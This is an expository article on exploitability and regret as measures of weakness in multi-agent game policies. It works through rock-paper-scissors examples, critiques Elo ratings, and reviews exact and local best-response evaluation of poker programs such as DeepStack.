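# Approximate exploitability and regret as measures of weakness in multi-agent policies

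## What exploitability and regret measure

Exploitability and regret both apply to a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each available action in every situation a player can face. Examples include a Go program and a neural network that steers a simulated football team. Exploitability, a measure from game theory, is the amount a player could lose to an opponent who knew the player's policy in full and prepared against it. Regret on a scenario is a related measure from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and reward. It is the gap between what the best possible play would earn from a particular starting position and what the player's policy earns from there.

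Researchers turned to these measures because a policy can perform very well on average and still have a severe weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go system. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though most amateur players can beat the program. KataGo had beaten other strong Go programs without this weakness being exposed.

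Go has roughly $10^{170}$ decision points, too many for anyone to compute exploitability exactly. For games this large, researchers report estimates, and the definitions determine whether an estimate is a lower or an upper bound on the true value.

### Best responses, equilibria and exploitability

Exploitability and regret are simplest to define in two-player zero-sum games, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where whatever one player wins the other loses. A game between two teams also fits if each team counts as one player. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) treats simulated football this way.

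Write $\pi = (\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for the pair of policies in play, also called a strategy profile, and $u_i(\pi)$ for the payoff that player $i$ can expect from it. The symbol $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policy of player $i$'s opponent. A *best response* to that opponent is any policy that earns the most against it:

$$b(\pi_{-i}) \in \arg\max_{\pi_i'} \; u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i})$$

A best response need not be a good policy in general, since it only has to do well against one fixed opponent. Fixing the opponent also makes it part of the environment, so a single learner faces an ordinary optimisation task and can use reinforcement learning to search for a best response.

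A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing policy alone. Every two-player zero-sum game has a *value*, $v_1^*$ for player 1 and $v_2^* = -v_1^*$ for player 2, and a player who follows an equilibrium policy gets at least that value in expectation, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee depends on the players' interests being exactly opposed. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), which extends exploitability to games with more players, notes that the traditional definition covers only the two-player zero-sum case.

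The distance from equilibrium starts from each player's incentive to deviate, the amount that player would gain by switching to a best response:

$$\delta_i(\pi) = u_i(b(\pi_{-i}), \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi)$$

It cannot be negative, because staying with the current policy is always an option. (Some papers, among them *ApproxED* (2023), call this quantity the player's regret.) *OpenSpiel* (2019), the paper that introduced a widely used software library for research on games, adds up the incentives to get *NashConv* and divides by the number of players $n$ to get *exploitability*:

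$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \delta_i(\pi), \qquad \text{Exploitability}(\pi) = \frac{\text{NashConv}(\pi)}{n}$$

Both are zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. In a zero-sum game the terms $u_i(\pi)$ sum to zero, so NashConv reduces to $u_1(b(\pi_2), \pi_2) + u_2(\pi_1, b(\pi_1))$. The first term is the most player 1 can win against $\pi_2$, so it measures the weakness of $\pi_2$. The second term measures the weakness of $\pi_1$ in the same way.

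One can also score a single policy. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines the exploitability of player 1's policy as the opponent's best-response payoff minus the opponent's game value, $u_2(\pi_1, b(\pi_1)) - v_2^*$. In games that favour one seat, even a perfect player in the worse seat loses a little on average, and the subtraction keeps that loss from counting against the policy. Adding the scores for the two seats cancels the game values and gives NashConv again.

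### A worked example

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win score 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The game's value is zero, and *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) points out that its only equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time. Suppose the *target policy*, the fixed policy whose weakness we want to measure, plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. An opponent who always plays the same action has the following expected scores.

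| Opponent always plays | Wins against | Loses against | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | scissors (0.2) | paper (0.3) | −0.1 |
| Paper | rock (0.5) | scissors (0.2) | 0.3 |
| Scissors | paper (0.3) | rock (0.5) | −0.2 |

Paper is the best response and earns 0.3. An opponent who mixes actions earns a weighted average of the last column, which cannot exceed 0.3. If both players use the target policy, each player's incentive to deviate is 0.3, so NashConv is 0.6 and exploitability is 0.3.

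Published figures do not all follow this convention. *OpenSpiel* divides NashConv by the number of players, which gives 0.3 here, and *StratFormer* (2026) also reports NashConv divided by two. *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2025) uses "exploitability" for the undivided sum, which is 0.6 for the same policies, and *ApproxED* treats exploitability and NashConv as synonyms. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* defines the exploitability of a pair as the larger of the two players' scores. This also gives 0.3, but only because the same policy is in both seats. With the equilibrium policy in one seat and the target in the other, the average is 0.15, while the sum and the maximum are both 0.3. A factor of two between papers may therefore be due only to a difference in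 definition.

### Why a limited search gives a lower bound

Suppose a program looks for the best response to the target policy but can choose only between rock and scissors, perhaps because its designer thought paper was never worth playing or because its training never reached paper. The best response it can find is rock, which has a payoff of −0.1.

The general point is that the maximum over a part of the options cannot exceed the maximum over all of them. If $\Pi'$ is the set of policies that the search can reach and $\Pi$ the set of all policies, then

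$$\max_{\pi' \in \Pi'} u_1(\pi', \pi_2) \;\le\; \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} u_1(\pi', \pi_2)$$

The opponent the search finds is an *approximate best response*, and its expected payoff is a lower bound on what the true best response would earn. *Approximate Exploitability* (2022) points out that exploitability computed from an approximate best response is therefore also a lower bound, exact only when the approximation matches the true best response. If the search finds an opponent that wins 0.3 per game, the target policy's worst-case loss is at least 0.3 per game. Finding one that wins only 0.02 does not prove that the target is nearly safe, since a better search might find a stronger opponent. When several searches give different figures, the highest is the one to keep because it is the tightest valid bound.

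The inequality applies to expected payoffs. A payoff estimated from a limited number of games has sampling error, so the estimate can exceed the true value by chance.

The estimate of −0.1 proves that the search failed to find a best response, because the true value cannot be below zero. In this symmetric game, an opponent who copied the target policy would break even, as would one who played each action a third of the time. Zero was therefore a known lower bound before the search, and −0.1 is a weaker one. The search missed even the copy, because copying the target requires playing paper and the search tried only the other two actions. Both of those actions lose to the target, but that is not evidence that the policy is sound, since it loses 0.3 per game to paper.

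This happens outside toy games. Poker researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h), where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. *Approximate Exploitability* cites a case from no-limit poker in which a limited search, run against the same fixed policy with the same rule for valuing positions, returned anything from −867 to 46 mbb/h depending only on which actions it could consider. The result of −867 is uninformative about the policy's strength, while 46 shows that the policy is exploitable by at least about that much.

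### Why match results do not replace exploitability

Policies can also be compared by having them play one another and counting the wins, but the result depends on which policies are in the pool. Lanctot and colleagues observe that a policy's quality depends on what the other players do and cannot be assessed apart from them. The target policy from the example earns 0.1 per game against a player who always plays rock and 0.2 against one who always plays scissors, and it loses 0.3 against one who always plays paper. In a pool of six rock players, three scissors players and one paper player, it averages 0.09. The equilibrium policy averages zero in any pool, so a league table for this pool would rank the exploitable policy above the unexploitable one. If five of the rock players are replaced with paper players, the same target policy averages −0.11.

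Results among strong players can also run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from the results of three Go programs. A version of DeepMind's AlphaGo that used a network to evaluate positions won 70% of its games against a version that used a network to propose moves. The move-proposing version won every game against a program called Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the position-evaluating version. The Elo system cannot represent such a circle, because it gives each player a single number and predicts results from the difference between two numbers. It would give rock, paper and scissors the same rating, and so predict an even chance in matches whose outcome is certain. When fitted to eight Go programs, Elo wrongly favoured the move-proposing version over the position-evaluating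 one, and the position-evaluating one over Zen.

Elo ratings also depend on the make-up of the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues note that an agent's rating rises if one adds many copies of an opponent it beats. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that when the true strengths do not fit Elo's assumptions, the long-run behaviour of the ratings depends on how often each pair of players meets.

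How common such circles are among strong players is disputed. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work by Czarnecki and colleagues, who argued that games like Go become more transitive as skill rises. If so, a tournament among the best players would be a fair guide to robustness. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) offers some counter-evidence from human play, pointing to violations of transitivity in records of chess, the game for which Arpad Elo designed his rating system. The KataGo result is harder to reconcile with Czarnecki and colleagues' argument. KataGo beats human professionals, the adversarial program beats KataGo, and most amateurs beat the adversarial program. Play among ordinary strong Go players may still be largely transitive, but that would be little evidence of robustness, because the opponent that matters for worst-case play need not be strong in the ordinary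 sense.

Newer ranking methods, such as α-Rank in *OpenSpiel*, are better at ranking agents whose results form a cycle. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) uses α-Rank alongside a voting-based rating to compare game-playing programs across more than 400 environments. These methods still use only results among the agents in the pool, so if no agent plays paper, they can't show how well paper would score. As a related precaution during development, Li and colleagues replace the benchmark opponent with the reigning champion from time to time, because programs that train against static opponents may overfit to those opponents' flaws.

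Match results are still useful because they measure how a policy fares against the opponents it is likely to meet, while exploitability assumes an opponent with complete knowledge of the policy and unlimited time to prepare. A user who expects ordinary opponents may reasonably care more about average results.

### Regret on one scenario

Exploitability is a single number for a whole game, so it does not show in which positions a policy goes wrong. Finding them requires a measure that applies to each starting situation separately. A *scenario* is one setting of an environment's free parameters, such as the layout of walls in a maze or the positions of the players and ball on a football pitch. Many papers call this a "level".

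For a single agent, Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, writes the regret of a policy $\pi$ on a scenario $\theta$ as the expected return of the best policy on that scenario minus the expected return of $\pi$:

$$\text{Regret}^\theta(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V^\theta(\pi') - V^\theta(\pi)$$

In a game between two sides, the value also depends on the opponent. Write $V^\theta(\pi_A, \pi_B)$ for what $\pi_A$ earns against $\pi_B$ from scenario $\theta$. The regret of the target policy $\pi_T$ is then

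$$\text{Regret}^\theta(\pi_T) = \max_{\pi'} V^\theta(\pi', \pi_T) - V^\theta(\pi_T, \pi_T)$$

The first term is what a best response earns against the target, and the second is what the target earns against itself. Their difference is the incentive to deviate described earlier, but for one side only and with play starting at $\theta$. The second term does not cancel, because there is no other side to add. Subtracting it means that a position counts as a weakness only if better play was available, so easy and impossible positions do not count. Suppose a goal is worth 1. If the attacking side starts with the ball in front of an empty net, the best policy and the target both score every time, and regret is 1 − 1 = 0. Regret is also zero from a position where no policy can score or concede before time runs out. But if two attackers face one defender, and the best policy would score in seven cases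 out of ten where the target scores in two, regret is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

Because the target plays both sides in the second term, the number can be read in two ways. It is how much more the target could have gained as attacker against its own defence, and also how much more that defence concedes to a better attacker. The formula does not distinguish missed chances from poor defending, so telling which occurred requires looking at the play.

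The best policy may also differ between scenarios. If a policy cannot fully observe which scenario it is in, zero regret in all of them may be impossible for any single policy.

Samvelyan describes exact regret as generally intractable because the best policy is usually unknown. In the football work, Samvelyan and colleagues replace the best policy with a collection of imperfect *reference policies*, which gives a lower bound on regret by the same argument as for a limited search.

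In equilibrium-finding algorithms such as counterfactual regret minimisation, "regret" has a different meaning from regret on a scenario, which describes a finished policy in one situation. At every decision point, these algorithms add up, over repeated rounds of play, how much better each action would have done than that round's policy. They use this running total to adjust the policy until its average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium.

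### Searching for many weaknesses at once

A search that kept only the highest-regret scenario would return one weakness, and the scenarios ranked just below it would probably be near-copies. *Quality-diversity* methods look instead for a collection of solutions that score well and differ from one another. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced MAP-Elites, the simplest widely used method of this kind. The user chooses a score and a few features of interest and divides the range of each feature into intervals, which gives a grid of cells called the *archive*. In one of Mouret and Clune's illustrations, the score is a robot's speed and the features include its height and weight, so the archive ends up holding the fastest tall, heavy robot found, the fastest short, light one, and so on. The algorithm starts by generating some random solutions and placing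 each in the cell that matches its features. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, copies the solution there with a small random change (a mutation), and measures the copy's score and features to find the cell where it belongs. If that cell is empty or holds a solution with a lower score, the algorithm puts the copy there and discards any old solution; otherwise it discards the copy. A mutated solution often belongs in a different cell from its parent, so progress in one part of the grid can supply starting points for another. In a search for a policy's weaknesses, the solutions are scenarios, the score is estimated regret, and the features might include the position of the ball. Some cells may stay empty, which Mouret and Clune say can happen because no solution with those features exists or because the search did not find one.

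## Exact and local best responses in poker

Two-player Texas hold'em has one version small enough for an exact best response to be computed and another far too large. In both, a hand starts with two forced bets, the big blind and a small blind half that size, and each player receives two private cards. Four rounds of betting follow, with three public cards dealt before the second round and one more before each of the last two. A player can fold (give up the pot), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. Calling when there is no bet to match is a "check". If nobody folds, the players show their cards and the better five-card hand wins the pot.

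In *limit* hold'em the rules fix the size of every bet, so a player never has more than three possible actions. In *no-limit* hold'em a player can bet any number of chips up to everything they have left (an "all-in" bet), which gives thousands of possible actions in a single situation. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports just under $10^{14}$ decision points for limit hold'em and more than $10^{160}$ for no-limit, where a decision point is one combination of public cards, betting so far and the acting player's private cards.

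### Computing an exact best response

Computing the best response to a fixed policy in two-player poker starts at the end of the game, where the rules determine the payoffs, and works backwards to the first decision. The responder cannot see the opponent's cards, so it must choose one action for all the hands the opponent might hold. The calculation weights each hand by its *reach probability*, the chance that the opponent was dealt that hand and then took every action observed so far.

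For example, suppose the pot is 10 big blinds in the last round, and the opponent is equally likely to hold a strong hand that beats the responder's or a weak hand that loses to it. The opponent bets 10 with three quarters of its strong hands and one quarter of its weak hands. After a bet, the reach probabilities are 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 for a strong hand and 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for a weak one. Calling wins 20 against a weak hand and loses 10 against a strong one, so its value weighted by these probabilities is 0.125 × 20 − 0.375 × 10 = −1.25. Folding is worth 0, so the best response folds. A responder who could see the opponent's cards would do better by calling only against weak hands, but no legal policy can do that.

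In general, let $g$ be the responder's hand, $h$ the opponent's hand, and $r_z(h)$ the reach probability of $h$ at an end point $z$ of the game, including the chance of the public cards. With $u_z(g,h)$ as the responder's payoff, the value of arriving at $z$ with hand $g$ is

$$v_z(g) = \sum_h r_z(h)\, u_z(g,h)$$

At each of the responder's decisions, the calculation takes the largest value among the actions. At the opponent's decisions and at deals, it sums the values of the branches, because the reach probabilities already account for the chance of each branch. The value at the start of the game is what the best response earns from that seat. Repeating the calculation for the other seat and averaging the two results gives exploitability, in the convention that divides NashConv by the number of players.

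Computing an exact best response takes only one pass through the game, but limit hold'em has $9.17 \times 10^{17}$ game states. (States outnumber decision points because a state specifies both players' cards.) Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, estimate that a computer examining three billion states per second would need ten years. They cut the time in four ways and still compute an exact answer.

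The first change is to walk a tree of *public states*, each defined by what a spectator who sees no private cards would know. A player can hold up to 1,326 pairs of private cards in one public state, and the opponent cannot tell them apart. The opponent's reach probabilities are therefore the same for every pair, and one set of queries to the policy is enough for all of them. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.

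To compare hands at the end of the game, the program also sorts them by strength and moves up the list once, tracking how likely the opponent is to hold a weaker, equal or stronger hand. It then corrects for hands that share a card, since both players cannot hold the same one. This gives the same result as checking every pair of hands, and the step runs 7.7 times faster.

Many deals differ only in which suit is which. Treating those deals as one makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller, provided that the policy under test plays them all the same way. The game after the first round also splits into 24,570 parts that can be computed independently. Each part takes about 4.5 minutes, so the full calculation takes 76 processor-days, or just over a day on 72 processors.

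Even with these savings, the calculation is infeasible for no-limit hold'em. The game has at least $10^{146}$ times as many decision points, so the calculation would take around $10^{146}$ days at the same rate.

### What the exact values showed

Johanson and colleagues first measured the exploitability of some trivial policies. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/h, the average of the 1,000 lost as the big blind and the 500 lost as the small blind. Always calling is exploitable for 1,163 mbb/h, always raising for 3,698, and an even mixture of calling and raising for 2,407. For comparison, a rule of thumb among professionals is that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 mbb/h.

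They then obtained the exact exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with the cooperation of the programs' creators. The table also gives each program's result against Rockhopper, which finished at the top of the competition.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/h) | Exact exploitability (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
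| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | n/a | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Match results are a poor guide to exploitability. Rockhopper beat Hyperborean.IRO by 3 mbb/h but is more than twice as exploitable. PULPO lost by only 9 mbb/h but is nearly three times as exploitable as Hyperborean.IRO. PULPO's designers were not aiming for an unexploitable policy, and it won the part of the competition that rewarded total winnings against the whole field.

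Johanson and colleagues also used the exact values to check the standard method for building such programs. Designers could not solve the full game, so they solved a simplified one, called an *abstraction*, in which groups of similar hands count as a single hand. Earlier work on a toy poker game had found that a finer abstraction could produce a more exploitable policy. In limit hold'em, Johanson and colleagues found that exploitability fell steadily as abstractions grew, for four different ways of grouping hands.

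Johanson and colleagues found that as the solving algorithm ran, the policy kept getting closer to an equilibrium of the simplified game, but its exploitability in the real game fell quickly and then began to rise slowly. They compare this to overfitting. A researcher who could measure only the simplified game would have seen steady improvement. They also solved a version that gave the winner of each pot an extra 4%, and the resulting policy was slightly less exploitable in real poker than one solved with the correct payoffs (261 mbb/h against 267).

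Even the most robust of the seven programs could lose 135 mbb/h, over 2.5 times the professionals' target. Johanson and colleagues add that an opponent who did not know the program's full policy in advance would be unlikely to win that much. By 2015 the program Cepheus had essentially solved limit hold'em, and research moved to the no-limit game, where nobody could run the same test.

### How local best response works

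*Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced *local best response* (LBR), which estimates a policy's exploitability as LBR's average winnings against it over many hands. LBR chooses each action as it comes up, looking only one action ahead, rather than constructing a complete policy in advance.

LBR keeps track of the opponent's *range*, the probability of each private hand the opponent could hold. At the start of a hand, every pair of cards that does not conflict with LBR's own is equally likely. Write $\pi(h)$ for the probability of hand $h$ and $\sigma(s,h,a)$ for the probability that the target policy takes action $a$ with hand $h$ in public state $s$. Whenever the opponent acts, LBR applies Bayes' rule by updating

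$$\pi(h) \leftarrow \pi(h)\,\sigma(s,h,a)$$

for every $h$ and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. The probabilities are exact, since LBR can query the target policy for any hand. This is also the main requirement of the method, since a program that only returns its chosen action, without probabilities for the other hands it might have held, does not supply enough information.

To compare actions, LBR needs the chance of winning the hand. It assumes that both players will check or call until the end, deals out every possible combination of remaining public cards, and averages the results against the opponent's range. Call this probability $wp$. Let $pot$ be the chips already in the pot and $asked$ the number LBR must add to match the opponent. With folding set at 0, the value of calling is

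$$U(\text{call}) = wp \cdot pot - (1 - wp)\cdot asked$$

A bet can also win at once by making the opponent fold. For a bet or raise of $a$ chips, LBR first adds up the probability that the opponent folds, $fp = \sum_h \pi(h)\,\sigma(s,h,\text{fold})$. It then works out the range of an opponent who does not fold, by multiplying each $\pi(h)$ by $1 - \sigma(s,h,\text{fold})$ and rescaling, and computes a new winning probability $wp'$ against that range. The value of the bet is

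$$U(a) = fp \cdot pot + (1-fp)\,\bigl[\,wp'\,(pot + a) - (1-wp')\,(asked + a)\,\bigr]$$

Local best response (LBR) calculates the value of every bet on a list chosen by the researcher and takes the action with the highest value. If no action has a value above 0, it folds.

In the earlier example, suppose the opponent's policy checks instead, with the pot still at 10 big blinds in the last round. It checks with a quarter of its strong hands and three quarters of its weak ones, so the updated range is 25% strong and 75% weak. Checking back is worth 0.75 × 10 = 7.5. If the policy would fold half of its weak hands and none of its strong ones to a bet of 10, then $fp$ = 0.375, and its range when it calls is 60% weak. The bet is worth 0.375 × 10 + 0.625 × (0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10) = 8.75, so LBR ranks it above checking. If the policy would fold every weak hand to an all-in bet of 195, going all-in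 would be worth 7.5 − 0.25 × 195 = −41.25, because only strong hands would call.

The formula is usually wrong about future play because it ignores all later betting and treats a raise by the opponent as a call. These errors can weaken the lower bound but do not invalidate it. They affect only which action LBR chooses, and its winnings still come from real hands played legally.

Lisý and Bowling report 95% confidence intervals for sampling error. To reduce the effect of luck, they had each side play every deal from both seats and replaced the result of the opponent's actual hand with an average over all the hands it could have held. Together, these techniques shortened the intervals by roughly 20%. Querying the target policy for all 1,326 hands after each bet that LBR considers takes the most computation. On one node of their cluster, a batch of 1,000 hands took about half an hour when LBR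 could only fold or call, and up to eight hours with a list of 56 bets.

### Tests on simple policies

Lisý and Bowling first tried LBR on policies that ignore their cards. They could calculate by hand the exploitability of a policy that always calls. The best response waits until all the community cards are dealt, then goes all-in if its chance of winning is above one half. It does this on half of all hands, winning three quarters of those bets and losing one quarter. With 200 big blinds per player, it earns 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. The table shows LBR's winnings, in whole big blinds per hand, by which actions it could use and in which rounds it could choose among them. In other rounds it had to check or call.

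| Actions allowed | Rounds | Always call | Half call, half raise | Random action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | All four | 0 | 7.1 | 15.7 |
| Fold, call | Last two | 0 | 16.2 | 2.2 |
| Fold, call, pot-sized bet, all-in | All four | 34.0 | 23.1 | 39.1 |
| Fold, call, pot-sized bet, all-in | Last two | 49.0 | 24.4 | 80.7 |

When it cannot bet, local best response (LBR) detects no weakness in a policy that loses 50 big blinds per hand to its best response. When it can bet in every round, it wins 34 big blinds per hand, about two thirds of the true value. Restricting the same bets to the last two rounds raises the result to 49. When Lisý and Bowling let LBR choose its actions only in the last round, it won the full 50 in expectation.

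LBR earns less when it can bet early because it goes all-in as soon as its chance of winning exceeds one half. Suppose it has a 60% chance now, and the next card will change this to 90% or 30% with equal probability. Going all-in immediately wins 200 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 40 big blinds on average. Betting only after a good card wins 200 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 160 half of the time, an average of 80 if we ignore the small pot lost after a bad card. Waiting is better here because this opponent will call the same bet later, but LBR's formula omits the value of waiting.

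Restricting LBR to later rounds does not always increase its winnings. Against the random policy, LBR with only fold and call won 15.7 when it could choose in every round and 2.2 when it could choose only in the last two.

### Competition programs in the no-limit game

The leading no-limit programs of the time also relied on abstraction. They grouped similar hands and limited bets to a handful of sizes, usually set as fractions of the pot. If an opponent bet a different amount, the program responded as if the bet were one of those sizes, a step known as *translation*.

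Baby Tartanian8 won the 2016 competition, and all matches among the top three programs ended with margins under 24 mbb/h. Lisý and Bowling were able to test the second- and third-place programs, Slumbot and Act1, and earlier University of Alberta entries named Hyperborean. The table combines their results with one more setting from Moravčík and colleagues. All figures are lower bounds on exploitability in mbb/h. "56 bets" means an all-in bet and 55 sizes from a twentieth of the pot to about 95 times the pot.

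| What LBR could do | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| 56 bets, all rounds | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| 56 bets in round two, then fold or call | 983 | 1,227 | 847 |
| 56 bets, last two rounds | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |
| Pot-sized bet or all-in, last two rounds | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |

Taking the best setting for each program, Lisý and Bowling conclude with 97.5% confidence that each is exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb/h. A player who folded every hand would lose 750 mbb/h. The programs' losses are more than a hundred times the margins that decided the competition.

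The results also show that much of the weakness comes from how the programs group hands. LBR won 3,852 mbb/h from Hyperborean 2014 using only a pot-sized bet and all-in, which the program already had in its simplified game. The program therefore had no unfamiliar bets to translate, so these losses must come from its hand grouping. Allowing LBR every bet in the simplified game raised its winnings to 4,789 mbb/h, while allowing 56 bet sizes gave 4,675. Only Hyperborean 2013 lost more when LBR used unfamiliar bet sizes.

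It is harder to tell which program is stronger. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, but Act1's highest LBR figure is lower, at 3,302 mbb/h against Slumbot's 4,020. Moravčík and colleagues use the same pair to illustrate how match results can differ from exploitability, saying that the programs were within 20 mbb/h of each other in play but that Act1 was 1,300 mbb/h less exploitable as measured by LBR. That gap depends heavily on the LBR setting. It is about 700 mbb/h between the highest figures, and it reverses when LBR can use 56 bets in every round, where Act1 lost three times as much as Slumbot. The LBR figures are lower bounds, so a better search could still show that Act1 is more exploitable.

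### Why a longer list of bets can find less

LBR won between 522 and 4,020 mbb/h against Slumbot across four settings that differed only in the actions and rounds it could use. Letting it bet in the first two rounds as well as the last two cut the result from 3,763 to 763. When it could bet only in the last two rounds, expanding its options from a pot-sized bet and all-in to 56 bet sizes lowered the result from 4,020 ± 115 to 3,763 ± 104. This drop is small, but the confidence intervals do not overlap.

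An exact best response cannot do worse when it has more actions to choose from, because it finds the best policy available. Local best response (LBR) instead picks the next action with the highest estimated value, assuming that nobody will bet again. A new action can have the highest estimate but lead to a worse result over the whole hand.

Suppose the situation in the earlier example arises in the third round instead, so that LBR estimates 7.5 for checking and 8.75 for a pot-sized bet. Suppose also that the last card changes nothing, and that the policy calls any last-round bet with any hand if both players checked the round before. If LBR checks in the third round, it can exploit this flaw by going all-in for 195 with a 75% chance of winning, which is worth 0.75 × 205 − 0.25 × 195 = 105 big blinds. But its estimate for checking leaves out later bets and is still 7.5, so LBR bets in the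 third round and never reaches the flaw. If the researcher forbids bets in the third round, LBR finds it.

Lisý and Bowling identify two errors that local best response (LBR) makes in practice. It bets large before it has learned much about the opponent's hand, and it makes the opponent fold while the pot is still small. Looking further ahead would reduce both errors but take much more computation. The practical alternative is to run LBR with several settings and keep the highest result.

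Nor is late betting a reliable rule for every program. Gruslys, Lanctot and colleagues (2020), in *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic*, trained a neural network to play a version of no-limit hold'em in which the only actions were fold, call, a pot-sized bet and all-in. That version has about $4.4 \times 10^{13}$ information states, which is no more than limit hold'em has, but an exact calculation would still have required running the network at every one of them. They used LBR instead, restricted to the same four actions or fewer, and got these results:

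| What LBR could do | LBR's winnings (chips per hand) |
|---|---|
| All four actions, all rounds | −519 ± 81 |
| Fold or call in rounds one and two, all four actions afterwards | −867 ± 87 |
| Fold or call, all rounds | 46 ± 26 |

*Approximate Exploitability* cites these bounds as a range from −867 to 46 mbb/h, but Gruslys and colleagues report them in chips. With the competition's big blind of 100 chips, a win of 46 chips per hand would be 460 mbb/h. The shortest list of actions produced the only positive bound. Delaying the bets, which worked very well against Slumbot, gave the worst result of the three.

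Before training, the network lost 704 chips per hand to LBR with all four actions. It won 561 ± 163 after one hour of training and 519 ± 81 after 18 days. This version of LBR could separate a random network from a trained one, but it could not detect any difference between an hour of training and 18 days.

### When the search finds no weakness

Lisý and Bowling could exactly measure the weakness of one program they tested, Full Cards, within a restricted game. Full Cards did not group hands, but it used only four actions (fold, call, pot-sized bet and all-in) and played with 100 big blinds instead of 200. According to Moravčík and colleagues, solving for this policy took about 14 processor-years, and the result filled almost two terabytes. A full best response limited to the same four actions won 90 mbb/h against it. LBR, with those actions available in the last two rounds, lost 536 mbb/h,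 more than 600 mbb/h below the full best response, so it did not detect the weakness.

The figure of 90 was also a poor guide to the whole game. When LBR could use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 mbb/h because the program had to translate unfamiliar bet sizes into ones it knew. LBR still won 1,849 mbb/h when limited to the minimum bet, two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in. Randomising the translation reduced the program's loss against the 56 bet sizes to 1,981 mbb/h.

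DeepStack, introduced by Moravčík and colleagues, avoids translation. Each time it has to act, it solves a small part of the game starting from the actual cards and bets on the table, instead of storing a complete policy. A neural network estimates the value of play beyond that part. DeepStack beat 33 professional players by 492 mbb/h over 44,852 hands. Moravčík and colleagues then tested it with LBR in four settings. The table shows the results in mbb/h beside those for Full Cards and for a program that folds whenever it faces a bet.

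| What LBR could do | Always fold | Full Cards | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | 250 | −424 | −428 ± 87 |
| Pot-sized bet or all-in, last two rounds | 750 | −536 | −383 ± 219 |
| 56 bets, last two rounds | 750 | 2,403 | −775 ± 255 |
| 56 bets in round two, then fold or call | 750 | 1,008 | −602 ± 214 |

The always-fold column is a useful check on LBR because that program's true exploitability is known to be 750. LBR found the full 750 in three settings. When it could not bet, it found only 250, because the always-fold program checks when there is nothing to call and so loses only its small blind, which it posts every other hand.

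LBR lost to DeepStack in every setting. Moravčík and colleagues list the lower bound on DeepStack's exploitability as 0 in their summary and explain that LBR could not find a positive one. Exploitability cannot be negative, so a loss of 383 or 775 mbb/h does not improve on that bound, as in the rock-paper-scissors example. The larger loss is also not evidence of a stronger program.

The tests are evidence that DeepStack lacks the particular flaws of its predecessors. With the same settings, LBR won thousands of mbb/h from Slumbot, Act1 and Hyperborean. Full Cards did well until LBR could make unfamiliar bets, but DeepStack withstood those bets. The fourth setting targeted the second round, where DeepStack relies most on its network's estimates, and LBR lost there too. Moravčík and colleagues say that the results do not prove DeepStack flawless, and conclude that finding its flaws would take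 a more sophisticated search than the one that exposed the earlier programs.

The tests do not establish how low DeepStack's exploitability is. A policy could be sound against every opponent that looks one action ahead and still lose heavily to one that plans over several rounds, as the example of the flaw in the last round illustrates. Full Cards shows that LBR can lose by hundreds of mbb/h to a policy with a known weakness. Theory does not give an upper limit on DeepStack's losses either. Moravčík and colleagues prove that exploitability stays below $k_1\epsilon + k_2/\sqrt{T}$, where $\epsilon$ is the error in the network's estimates, $T$ is the number of solving iterations and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. They acknowledge that this guarantee no longer holds when DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes in its lookahead, as it does to play at human speed.

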